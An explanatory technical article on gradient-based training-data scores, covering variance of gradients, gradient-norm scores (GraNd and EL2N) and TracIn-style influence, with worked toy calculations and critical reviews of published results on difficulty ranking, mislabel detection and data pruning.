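# Estimating example difficulty and training-data influence from gradients: variance of gradients, gradient norms and TracIn

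## The gradient of a single training example and the two questions it is used to answer

Researchers compute gradient-based example scores to sort the data a neural network learned from. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which training changes a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. Each example contributes to these changes, and its gradient describes that contribution. Researchers use gradients to identify examples the model has trouble with, which helps them find wrong labels or shrink a dataset. They also use gradients to identify the training examples that influenced a particular prediction, which helps them trace a mistake back to its source.

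### One training step, in numbers

We can work by hand with a small classifier that tells cats from dogs and receives each picture as two numbers. It has four *parameters*, or adjustable numbers: two weights for "cat" and two for "dog". To compute a class's score, or *logit*, it multiplies each of the picture's numbers by the corresponding weight for that class and adds the results. With cat weights (0.5, 0) and dog weights (0, 0.5), the picture (2, 1) gets a cat logit of 1.0 and a dog logit of 0.5.

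The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Here it gives 0.622 for cat and 0.378 for dog. The *loss* measures how wrong the answer is. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. Our picture carries the label "cat", so its loss is −ln 0.622, or 0.474. A fully confident correct answer would have a loss of 0.

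The *per-example gradient* lists how fast one example's loss would rise as each parameter increases. For softmax with cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the other), which is −0.378 for cat and 0.378 for dog. Multiplying each slope by the picture's two numbers gives gradients of (−0.755, −0.378) for the cat weights and (0.755, 0.378) for the dog weights.

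The gradient points uphill, so *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w \ell(w_t, z)$$

Here $w_t$ is the parameters at step $t$, $\ell$ is the loss, $z$ is the example with its label, and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, which sets the length of the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the cat weights become (0.576, 0.038) and the dog weights become (−0.076, 0.462). The probability of "cat" rises to 0.706 and the loss falls to 0.348.

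Each training step usually combines the gradients of a group of examples, called a *minibatch*. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) averages these gradients, while *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) adds them, so the same learning rate means a much longer step in the second paper's notation. One pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*. During training, the software saves copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*. Almost nobody keeps the parameters from every step, so scores that depend on earlier stages of training usually have to be computed from the checkpoints.

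### Two gradients that people confuse

The gradient above describes how the example would change the model's parameters. We call it the *parameter gradient* where it could be confused with the *input gradient*, which measures how fast one class's logit changes as each pixel changes, with the parameters held fixed. The input gradient shows which parts of the picture the cat score is sensitive to, and it does not depend on the loss.

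In the toy classifier, the input gradient of the cat logit is (0.5, 0) for every picture, because it equals the cat weights. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) points out that in a linear model, any score based on this gradient is the same for every example and so cannot rank them. For linear models, its experiments instead use the gradient of the softmax probability, which does vary between examples. Networks with nonlinear layers avoid this problem because their input gradients differ from picture to picture.

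Even in the toy model, the parameter gradient differs between examples, and it depends on the label. Relabeling the picture (2, 1) as "dog" raises its loss from 0.474 to 0.974 and the length of its parameter gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) from 1.19 to 1.97. The input gradient of the cat logit stays at (0.5, 0).

Variance of gradients (VoG) measures how much an example's input gradients change between checkpoints. GraNd and TracIn use parameter gradients instead. GraNd is the expected norm of an example's gradient, and TracIn takes the dot product of two examples' gradients. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) distinguishes VoG from GraNd in this way, but the literature sometimes confuses the two kinds of gradient, and some of the confusion comes from the paper that introduced VoG. *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients*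 (Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, 2020) formally defines VoG using the gradient of a logit with respect to pixels, but its introduction says that difficult examples "exhibit higher variance in gradient updates throughout training". An update is a change to the parameters, and the VoG formula contains no such changes. The phrase therefore suggests that VoG measures how much an example's effect on the parameters varies during training, when it actually measures how much the logit's sensitivity to the pixels varies.

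### What "hard" can mean

A difficulty score gives each example one number, but what that number should measure is less settled than the name suggests. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) call hardness "a vague and ill-defined term in the literature". They found that papers apparently trying to measure the same quantity had tested their scores on different things. They sort hard examples into three groups.

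- **Mislabelled.** The picture is ordinary and the label is wrong. The errors may fall evenly across classes, follow a pattern between classes, or depend on the picture itself, as when a car gets the label "truck" more readily than a car gets "dog".
- **Outside the training distribution.** The label may be fine, but the process that produced the rest of the data would not have produced this input. It can be a near miss, such as a photograph with added noise, or something unrelated, such as a picture of a dog in a set of handwritten digits.
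- **Atypical.** The example is rare but valid, like an object seen from an odd angle. In probability terms it sits in the thin tail of the distribution, where an outsider has probability zero.

Agarwal and colleagues use a fourth meaning. To check VoG on a problem with a known answer, they drew points from two round clusters and counted a point as challenging if it lay close to the *decision boundary*, the line where the classifier switches from one class to the other. Such a point need not be mislabelled, foreign or even rare. The picture (1, 1) lies on this boundary in the toy classifier at its starting weights, because both logits equal 0.5 and the model gives each class a probability of one half.

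These meanings call for different responses. A wrong label needs correcting, while Seedat and colleagues suggest filtering out the outsiders but keeping the atypical examples, and perhaps collecting more of them. However, a single number is often not enough to distinguish these cases. At the starting weights, the classifier gives an unusual but genuine cat with the numbers (1, 2) a probability of 0.378 of being a "cat", so the loss is 0.974 and the parameter gradient has length 1.97. The ordinary cat (2, 1) with the wrong label "dog" has exactly the same loss and gradient length. Deleting every example above a threshold would therefore discard the genuine cat along with the mislabelled one. Seedat and colleagues concede that one cannot tell from scores of this kind which type of hardness a dataset contains; a person has to look at the data or know beforehand.

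### What "influence" can mean

An influence score describes a pair of examples, one training example and one test example. A "test example" here is any example whose prediction we want to explain, including one from the training set. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) uses the term more loosely when it calls VoG "another influence score", since VoG takes only one example and so cannot measure how one example affected another.

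Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, show that even for a single pair the word covers definitions that do not line up. The older definition compares two training sets. Train with the example $z$, train again without it, and subtract:

$$I_{\text{remove}}(z, z') = \ell(w_{\text{without } z}, z') - \ell(w_{\text{with } z}, z')$$

where $z'$ is the test example and each $w$ is the final set of parameters. This is *leave-one-out retraining*. A positive value means that the example helped. The other definition, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced as the ideal behind TracIn, leaves the training set alone and follows a single run through time. It adds up the drop in the test loss over the steps that used $z$:

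$$I_{\text{share}}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\; z_t = z} \big[\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')\big]$$

If each step uses one example, these shares sum exactly to the total fall in the test loss over training. Suppose the test picture in the toy example is (1, 1), with the label "cat". The step on (2, 1) lowered its loss from 0.693 to 0.586, so that step's credit is 0.107. The credit is positive because the two parameter gradients point in broadly the same direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives this relation from the update rule in a few lines.

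"Without the example" can mean several things, because training involves chance in the starting parameters and in the order of the data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) distinguishes the average result over freshly started models from the result of one run with its starting point and data order fixed. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) uses a narrower version, which replays the same run and drops the example from a single step. The average over fresh runs takes the most computation to measure, because the effect of one example tends to be small compared with the variation between runs. According to the scaling that Hammoudeh and Lowd give, halving the error of the estimate takes about four times as many training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) detected the effect for a small network trained on a dataset about concrete, but the differences were tiny and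 showed up only with a very large number of runs.

### Why duplicates pull the two meanings apart

Suppose the toy classifier's training set consists of two identical copies of the cat (2, 1). Training starts from the same weights as before, keeps the learning rate at 0.1, and makes 100 passes, with one example per step. The loss on the test picture (1, 1) falls from 0.693 to about 0.055.

Training again for 100 passes with one copy deleted gives a final loss of about 0.082, so each copy has an influence of 0.027 by the first definition. With both copies deleted, the classifier learns nothing and the loss stays at 0.693, which is 0.638 higher than with both present. Deleting the pair therefore has more than ten times the effect of the two separate deletions added together. The second definition divides the 0.638 between the copies, with about 0.35 going to the one that comes first in each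 pass and 0.29 to the other.

Pruthi and colleagues object to leave-one-out retraining because deleting one of several copies of an example probably changes nothing, even though the model learned from the copies together. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) makes a related point about a test example that is an exact copy of a training example. Removing the training copy may hardly shift the decision boundary if its neighbours hold the boundary in place, although one would expect that copy to be the most influential.

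The effect shows up in real models. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 versions of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small, older language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions, each with its true answer and four near-copies that differed by one token (a word or piece of a word). Compared with models that had not seen a record, models that had seen it had a lower loss on it, by an average of 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with near-copies. Yet the models had learned the records with near-copies better. Given only the question, they reproduced the answer with an average overlap score of 0.363, against 0.070 for unique records. Averaging over random halves is not strict leave-one-out, but the near-copies mask a record's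 effect in the same way.

The same team found naturally occurring pairs of near-identical photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In one pair, training on the first photograph had an influence of 0.6680 on the model's prediction for that photograph, and training on the second had an influence of 0.6681 on the same prediction.

Which question is better depends on who is asking, although Pruthi and colleagues conclude that removal is the "inferior" one when the data contain copies. If a publisher demands the deletion of one document, the small leave-one-out figure correctly forecasts the effect of deleting it. An engineer who wants to know where a model picked up a habit will be badly misled by that figure, and could judge each copy harmless in turn. The share of the loss change measures what happened when the example came up, but not whether the model would have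 learned the same thing from another example a few steps later. The shares also depend on the chance order of the examples, so the two identical copies in the toy case get different shares. In larger models, Hammoudeh and Lowd report, the gap between identical examples can reach several orders of magnitude, which is one reason practical versions score every example at the same checkpoints.

### How researchers grade the scores

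Tests of these methods often use the same few measures. *Spearman correlation* compares two rankings of the same items and is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. *Precision* is the fraction of flagged examples that are bad, and *recall* is the fraction of bad examples that are flagged.

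Suppose 500 of 10,000 pictures have wrong labels, and an inspector who checks the 1,000 highest-scoring pictures finds 400 of them. Precision is 40% and recall is 80%. When bad examples are rare, a score can have a high AUROC even though most of the examples it flags are fine, so it helps to report precision as well. Seedat and colleagues report both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. They also use Spearman correlation to check whether a score ranks examples the same way when the model is retrained from scratch. Pruthi and colleagues plot recall against the fraction of the ranking inspected. Both teams know which examples are bad because they introduced the errors themselves. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the training pictures the incorrect label that a trained model scored highest, which is a harder test than using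 random labels. There is no such known answer for the influence of one training example on one test example, so influence scores are usually checked by retraining, although what it means to train "without the example" is ambiguous.

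## Variance of gradients: how the score is computed and what it picks out

Variance of gradients (VoG) scores an example by how much its input gradient changes between checkpoints. Agarwal and colleagues designed it for people auditing large datasets who can look at only a small part of them. It takes little compute because it reuses checkpoints that many training runs save anyway and needs one gradient computation per image per checkpoint. The c-score, another difficulty ranking that Agarwal and colleagues cite, requires training up to 20,000 networks per dataset.

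### From checkpoints to a score

The calculation starts with one image and one checkpoint, for which the software computes the input gradient of one logit. That logit belongs either to the labelled class or to the class that the network predicts, so VoG also works on images without labels. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, and therefore three slopes per pixel. Agarwal and colleagues average the three, which turns the 3 × 32 × 32 slopes of a small photograph into a 32 × 32 grid. They repeat this at $K$ checkpoints, take the variance over the checkpoints separately at each pixel, and average over the $N$ pixels:

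$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} S_{t,i} \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(S_{t,i}-\mu_i\right)^2 \qquad \text{VoG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

where $S_{t,i}$ is the slope at pixel $i$ and checkpoint $t$.

For example, a grey image with two pixels might have gradients of (1, 0), (3, 0) and (2, 3) at three checkpoints. The first pixel's slopes are 1, 3 and 2. Their mean is 2, the squared distances from it are 1, 1 and 0, and the variance is 0.67. The second pixel's slopes are 0, 0 and 3, with a mean of 1, squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, and a variance of 2. The image's variance-of-gradients score is the average of 0.67 and 2, which is 1.33. The second pixel contributes three times as much as the first, because the class score did not depend on it until the last checkpoint.

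The formula printed by Agarwal and colleagues differs slightly from the one above. It has a square root over the $1/K$ alone, whereas a variance has no root and a standard deviation has a root over the whole expression. With three checkpoints, the printed version multiplies every variance by √3, so our image scores 2.31. This doesn't change the ranking if every image has the same number of checkpoints, because all scores grow by the same factor. A root over the whole expression can change the ranking. For example, an image with pixel variances of 0 and 4 has a higher average variance than an image with 1.5 and 1.5 (2 against 1.5), but a lower average standard deviation (1 against 1.22). It therefore helps to check which quantity each implementation averages before comparing their scores.

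Averaging the colour channels also discards information, because slopes of opposite sign cancel out and the average doesn't show which channel a slope came from. Suppose the cat score depends only on a pixel's red value at one checkpoint and only on its blue value at the next, with a slope of 3 each time. The average over the three channels is 1 at both checkpoints, so VoG doesn't detect the change.

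In the last step, Agarwal and colleagues compare each image with others of its class by subtracting the class's mean score and dividing by the class's standard deviation. If cats have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, our image scores 0.67, meaning it is two thirds of a standard deviation above the cat average. After this step every class averages zero, so the score can no longer show that one class is harder than another. This discards useful information, because Agarwal and colleagues found that classes with a higher average VoG also had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.65 across the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.59 across the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

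The code that Agarwal and colleagues released offers three versions of the score for their toy experiment: raw, class-normalised, and the absolute value of the class-normalised score. The third treats an image far below its class average like an image far above it, so a list of the highest absolute scores can mix the most volatile images with the most stable ones.

### What changes the score and what does not

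This calculation does not use the loss, and it uses the label only to select the logit. If someone relabels a cat image as "dog", VoG uses the gradient of the dog logit instead of the cat logit.

The linear cat-and-dog classifier shows that VoG can be unrelated to difficulty. Its cat logit has the same input gradient for every picture, and one training step moved that gradient from (0.5, 0) to (0.576, 0.038). With these two checkpoints, every cat has a VoG of 0.0009, whatever its loss. Normalising within the class would divide zero by zero, because every score equals the class mean and the standard deviation is zero.

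VoG scores differ between images only because networks are nonlinear. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, and the gradient of the class score can change abruptly at each threshold. Suppose the cat logit is twice the amount by which the sum of two pixels exceeds a threshold, and zero below it. Between two checkpoints, training raises the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5. The picture (1, 1) starts above the threshold and ends below it, so its input gradient drops from (2, 2) to (0, 0) and its VoG is 1. The picture (3, 1) is above the threshold at both checkpoints, so its gradient stays at (2, 2) and its VoG is 0. The parameters changed in the same way for both pictures, but the threshold moved past only the first picture's pixel sum.

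Agarwal and colleagues connect these changes of slope to difficulty through the loss. They expect easy examples to have low variance "because the loss from these examples does not consistently dominate the model training". This explanation requires a large loss to produce a large parameter gradient, which it usually does, and the resulting update to change the slope of the class score near that example. The second condition can fail, since adding a constant to the cat logit would lower the loss on a difficult cat image without changing any input gradient. The argument is plausible because flexible networks may well fit odd examples by changing the slope around them, but it is a hypothesis about how networks learn and does not follow from the formula.

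An example's own loss can't be the whole explanation either, because Agarwal and colleagues also use VoG to rank test images, which contribute no loss to training. A test image's slopes change only because training on other images, perhaps similar ones, changed the parameters.

Agarwal and colleagues give a more convincing version of the hypothesis in the notes accompanying the released code. They expect the gradients of easy examples to settle early and then stay within a narrow range, which VoG can detect if the checkpoints come from the right part of training. But the gradients of a well-learned image can keep changing, because cross-entropy continues to fall as the gaps between logits widen, even after the predictions are correct. Doubling all of a network's logits, for example, multiplies every raw VoG by four without changing the predicted classes.

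### Do high scores go with errors?

Agarwal and colleagues checked the score on two clusters of points. They trained a network with one hidden layer of ten units for 15 epochs, and it classified every test point correctly. The points nearest the decision boundary, which they considered hard, had the highest scores.

This result is harder to interpret because the appendix calls the network "linear", and a linear network would give all points of a class the same score. Either the hidden layer was nonlinear, or the experiment used the gradient of something other than the logit. If it used the softmax probability, the result would be much less informative, because that probability changes fastest at the boundary, where both classes are equally likely.

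In their main experiments, Agarwal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 350 epochs and computed input gradients every ten epochs. They also trained a larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and saved 32 checkpoints. They then sorted the test images by VoG and plotted the error rate along the ranking.

Errors became more common as VoG rose on all three datasets, and the top tenth had the highest error rate. In Agarwal and colleagues' plots, the rates range from roughly 10% to 20% on CIFAR-10, from 30% to 40% on CIFAR-100 and from 22% to 27% on ImageNet. The difference is small on ImageNet, where the network's overall error was 23.3% and it still classified almost three quarters of the highest-scoring tenth correctly. The ranking also worked when the gradient came from the predicted class instead of the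 labelled one, so it can be used to audit new, unlabelled images.

The same model makes fewer errors on low-VoG test images because they are easier, although the abstract of Agarwal and colleagues' paper describes this as an improvement in the model's generalisation. They measured errors on groups of images and did not retrain a model without the high-scoring images, but *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* credits them with producing better models by removing noisy examples.

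The lowest-scoring photographs tend to show a whole object in the centre of a plain, often white background. The highest-scoring ones have cluttered backgrounds, extreme close-ups, side views, blur or partly hidden objects. Agarwal and colleagues show the 25 images at each end of the ranking, for the whole dataset and for a few classes, which gives a good idea of what an auditor would see. But they did not ask people to rate images without knowing the scores, so it is hard to say how consistently the pattern holds further from the extremes.

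### Why the ranking can turn upside down

VoG depends on which stage of training the checkpoints come from. Agarwal and colleagues computed one score from the first three epochs and another from the last three. The highest-scoring images had the most errors under the late score but the fewest under the early score.

Their explanation is that the network learns from easy examples first, and that hard ones dominate the changes later. The invented slopes below, for one pixel in an easy image and one in a hard image, show how this reverses the ranking.

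| Image | Slopes at six checkpoints | VoG, first three | VoG, last three | VoG, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.56 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Hard | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 2 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.14 |

The easy image's gradient changes quickly and then settles, while the hard image's gradient hardly changes until the second half of training. The early score therefore ranks the easy image far higher, and the late score ranks the hard image higher. With all six checkpoints, the two images' scores nearly tie, but the easy image scores slightly higher, which is the wrong order for an auditor who wants to see hard images first.

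In the real experiments, evenly spaced checkpoints covered a long run, so the first few epochs had little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the last three checkpoints are enough and report only a minimal difference from using all of them. But on ImageNet, the plotted error rates range from about 15% to 27% when the score uses only the late checkpoints, compared with 22% to 27% when it uses all of them. The late score seems to separate easy images from hard ones better, as one would expect if the early checkpoints pull in the opposite direction. In the released code, the late ImageNet checkpoints come from steps 30,024, 31,275 and 32,000 of a 32,000-step run, so the late score reflects only what was still changing at the very end.

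The reversal is also less general than the main text suggests. The main text reports it across all datasets and networks, but the appendix adds that on the CIFAR datasets it appears only when the early stage uses a learning rate of 0.001, lower than the standard recipe's initial 0.1. In the two-cluster problem, the example in the code from Agarwal and colleagues uses the early checkpoints, yet the points near the boundary already score highest. This may be because the clusters are simple enough to learn in five epochs. "Early" is probably better defined by how much the network has learned than by a fixed number of epochs.

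The early score can also reflect features that have little to do with difficulty. In CIFAR-100, the apples with the lowest early VoG were disproportionately red, while those with low late VoG tended to have plain backgrounds.

### How well VoG finds shuffled labels

To test whether VoG finds images that a network can only memorise, Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the training labels. They trained the network until it fitted every label, then compared the scores of images with shuffled and untouched labels. On CIFAR-10, the mean VoG was 0.85 (standard deviation 0.75) for the 10,000 images with shuffled labels and 0.62 (0.54) for the other 40,000. On CIFAR-100, the means were 0.82 (0.71) and 0.54 (0.46). A t-test for a difference in means gave a p-value below 0.001 on both datasets, and Agarwal and colleagues concluded that VoG is "discriminative" between memorised and other examples.

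A p-value this low means that a difference of this size would be very unlikely if the two groups had the same true mean. It is little evidence that the score is useful, because with 50,000 images even a trivial difference can produce a p-value this low. On CIFAR-10, a gap of about 0.026 between the means would have been enough, and a score with a gap that small would be almost useless for finding wrong labels.

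Agarwal and colleagues do not give an effect size, but we can calculate one from their figures. The CIFAR-10 gap of 0.23 is about 0.4 of the typical standard deviation within a group. If scores in both groups were normally distributed, a random image with a shuffled label would outscore a random one with an untouched label about 60% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.63 for CIFAR-100. Both figures are estimates, and the normal assumption is rough because the scores may be skewed. The true separation is slightly better, because about one in ten shuffled CIFAR-10 labels will match the correct class by chance.

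The score is somewhat more useful at the top of the list, which is the only part an auditor would check. Scores in the shuffled group are more spread out, so a disproportionate share of the very high scores come from that group. Under the same normal assumption, about 45% of the top-scoring tenth on CIFAR-10 would have shuffled labels, compared with 20% of the whole dataset. Checking that tenth would find more than twice as many shuffled labels as checking the same number of examples at random, but fewer than a quarter of all the shuffled labels.

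Class-normalised scores average zero over the training set, so the two groups cannot both have positive means, as they do in the published figures. Those figures must therefore come from another version of VoG, and it is unclear whether the recommended version would separate the groups equally well.

### Images from outside the training data

Agarwal and colleagues also used VoG to detect images unlike the training data, which should score higher than ordinary ones. Their first test compared VoG with nine other methods on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption. VoG reached an average AUROC of 85.4%, ahead of seven methods, including one that fits a Gaussian distribution (80.6%) and principal component analysis (77.7%). Two methods did better, at 89.9% and 95.9%. Both use autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild images, and flag the images that are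 rebuilt badly. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these two methods need additional models and clean training data, whereas VoG uses existing checkpoints.

A second comparison is closer to everyday practice because its baseline, the *maximum softmax probability*, is just as convenient and takes a single run of the finished network. It is the probability that a classifier gives to its top class, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and tested them with images from five other sources. VoG had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations, with an average gain of 2.6 percentage points.

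The results behind that average differ widely between networks. VoG won all five comparisons on a WideResNet and four of five on a ResNet-18. On a DenseNet, it won only two and was 1.4 points behind on average. It also trailed by 7.6 points at detecting pure random noise on both the ResNet-18 and the DenseNet, which is surprising because noise looks nothing like a photograph of a cat or a car. One possible reason is that an image can be very far from the training data without lying where the gradients keep changing.

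The hardest test used ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that fall outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes and were chosen because classifiers confidently mislabel them. Agarwal and colleagues found 30% of these images in the top quarter of the VoG ranking and 24% in the bottom quarter. A random ranking would put 25% in each. VoG therefore did only slightly better than chance, and an auditor who checked only the top quarter would miss 70% of the images.

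### Applying VoG to text

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so VoG needs a different input gradient for text. Language models first turn each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (Anand, Tan and Minakova, 2023) uses these numbers in place of pixels. It takes the gradient of the labelled class's logit with respect to every number in the embeddings, computes the variance over ten checkpoints, and averages the results. The paper's formula repeats the odd square root from the image paper, but its algorithm uses the variance without it.

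Embeddings are an imperfect analogue of pixels because a sentence's embeddings can change during training, while an image's pixels stay fixed. The gradients in the text version can therefore vary because the function from embeddings to class score changed, because the sentence's embeddings changed, or both.

Anand and colleagues used VoG to shrink a training set, assuming that a model can do without many of its easy examples. They trained a small version of the language model BERT on SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. After they removed the 45% of examples with the lowest VoG, accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 85.5% on the full data. This was better than random removal, and the method required one training run and no tuning. When they removed less than about 10% of the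 examples, VoG did no better than random removal.

In the same experiments, VoG did much worse at detecting wrong labels. Anand and colleagues added label noise until 20% of the training labels were wrong, then measured how much the examples with the lowest VoG overlapped with the mislabelled ones. If VoG ranked mislabelled examples as hard, few of them should have been among the lowest-VoG examples, but the overlap was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for a random selection. Removing low-VoG examples still helped accuracy more than removing random ones, so the score was picking out something useful other than label errors.

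Anand and colleagues at Amazon's Alexa division tried VoG on Japanese voice-assistant requests. They sampled training examples with probability proportional to their scores, dropping 52% of the data. The error rate for recognising the general subject of a request, such as music or shopping, rose by 2.9% relative to the full-data model, compared with 6.0% when data was removed at random.

This advantage depended on the normalisation. The 2.9% came from scores normalised over the whole dataset. With the class-by-class normalisation that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, the increase was 5.5%, slightly worse than the 5.2% from random sampling that kept each subject's share constant. On SNLI, however, class normalisation gave the better results. SNLI has three classes, while the assistant handled many subjects of very different sizes. Smaller or more complex subjects tended to have higher scores,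 and normalising within each subject made those differences harder to use.

They also removed about half of the historical data from the training set and tested the resulting model on real users for 11 days. Requests that the assistant could not act on fell by 1.2%, and a general measure of defects did not change significantly. Defects among less common requests rose by 0.56%, which was only just statistically significant. The trial shows that much of the data was redundant, but it is weaker evidence about VoG, because the sampling score averaged VoG with a separate estimate of each request's complexity, and no group of users received a model trained on a random half.

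*Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) found no such benefit. It trained a BERT model on 23,541 social media posts, a fifth of them sexist, and averaged class-normalised VoG over three runs. Removing 5% to 30% of the posts by VoG was no better than removing them at random, whether the easy or the hard posts were removed first. Removing more of the easy posts made performance on similar data much worse than random removal did. Removing up to half the posts at random had little effect. VoG also did not distinguish the sexist posts that the model misclassified from those it recognised.

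The scores reported in the paper give some reason for caution about the implementation. The five highest are between 0.042 and 0.048, and the five lowest are around −0.0045. They cannot be raw variances, because some are negative, and they are far too small to be in units of a standard deviation, since some scores would then exceed 1. A scaling error would not change the order within each class, but it could distort comparisons between sexist and non-sexist posts. Because the dataset is so unbalanced, that could affect which posts the pruning removed.

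All of these models assign one label to a whole text. Chatbots and other generative models instead produce a logit for every possible next token at every position, so computing VoG for a document would need a rule for choosing or combining those logits. Anand and colleagues name such models as a next step. For very large text collections, they suggest scoring groups of similar documents, since scoring each document would be difficult.

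### A use in 2026

VoG is still in use, though sometimes in combination with other measures. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) studied why image networks perform worse on infrared images of prostate tissue than on ordinary colour images of the same tissue after staining. To identify hard training images, the researchers averaged seven measures, including VoG from ten checkpoints. They combined measures because the score on any single one might reflect membership of a particular subgroup rather than difficulty. Removing the hardest 5% of the training images raised test accuracy on the infrared images by 2.4 percentage points. This result doesn't show how much VoG contributed, because they used the average of all seven measures.

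Oh and colleagues describe VoG as the variance of gradient "magnitudes", which is a different quantity. Suppose the gradient of a two-pixel image is (3, 0) at the first checkpoint, (0, 3) at the second and (−3, 0) at the third. Its length is 3 every time, so the variance of the magnitudes is zero, even though the class score came to depend on a different pixel and then reversed its response to the first one. The pixel variances are 6 and 2, and averaging them gives a VoG of 4.

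## Gradient-norm scores: GraNd and its shortcut EL2N

VoG leaves out the loss and tracks how a network's sensitivity to pixels changes. GraNd, short for gradient norm, starts from the loss and measures how strongly an example pulls on the parameters at a given point in training. Paul and colleagues define it as the length of the per-example gradient, averaged over training runs:

$$\text{GraNd}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{w_t}\,\big\lVert \nabla_w \ell(w_t;\,x,y) \big\rVert_2$$

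The average is over everything that differs between runs, such as the starting parameters and the order of the minibatches. In a single run of the toy classifier, the cat (2, 1) scores 1.19 at the starting weights.

GraNd averages the lengths of the gradients across runs. An example whose gradient is (3, 0) in one run and (−3, 0) in another has a GraNd score of 3, even though its average gradient is zero.

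### A limit on what one example can do

Paul and colleagues justify the score with a short proof about a single training step. They treat training as a continuous movement of the parameters, which is a reasonable approximation when the steps are small. Suppose we watch the loss on some other example, whose gradient is $g^*$. SGD moves the parameters against the sum of the minibatch's gradients $g_i$, so this loss falls at the rate

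$$\Delta = \eta\, g^* \cdot \sum_i g_i$$

Removing example $j$ from the step removes one term from the sum. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

$$|\Delta - \Delta_{\text{without } j}| = \eta\,|g^* \cdot g_j| \le \eta\,\lVert g^*\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert = c\,\lVert g_j\rVert$$

The constant $c$ depends on the learning rate and on the example whose loss we are tracking, but not on which training example we remove. Ranking the training examples by gradient length therefore ranks them by the maximum effect each could have on any other example's loss at that moment.

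The proof relies on summing the gradients in a minibatch. If the software instead averaged over the examples left after a removal, each would count for slightly more, and the difference would contain extra terms.

In the toy classifier, the test picture (1, 1), labeled "cat", has a gradient of length 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bound on the change in the rate from removing the cat (2, 1) is 0.119. The actual change is 0.113, close to the bound. But a picture (2, −2) labeled "dog" has a much longer gradient, of length 3.52, and removing it has no effect on (1, 1) because the two gradients are at right angles.

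An example with a small score must therefore have a small effect at that step, but one with a large score may not have a large effect, because, as Paul and colleagues note, large gradients can cancel out. For instance, two copies of the picture (1, 1), one labelled "cat" and one "dog", each have a gradient of length 1 at the starting weights, but the gradients point in opposite directions, so together they leave the parameters unchanged. Deleting both copies changes nothing in that step, although deleting only one would. The score also doesn't depend on the gradient's direction, so an example that moves the model in a harmful direction scores as high as one that moves it equally far in a useful direction.

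### From the gradient to the error

Computing GraNd requires a separate gradient for every example. EL2N, short for error L2 norm, needs only the predicted probabilities. To derive it, Paul and colleagues split the per-example gradient into one part for each class:

$$g = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\psi_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and $\psi_k$ is the gradient of class $k$'s logit with respect to the parameters. The squared length of this sum is

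$$\lVert g\rVert^2 = \sum_k (p_k-y_k)^2\lVert\psi_k\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\ne l}(p_k-y_k)(p_l-y_l)\,\psi_k\cdot\psi_l$$

If the logit gradients of different classes are roughly orthogonal, meaning at right angles, the second sum is close to zero. If they also have roughly the same length for every class and every example, that length multiplies all scores equally and does not affect the ranking. This leaves the length of the error:

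$$\text{EL2N}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{w_t}\,\lVert p - y\rVert_2$$

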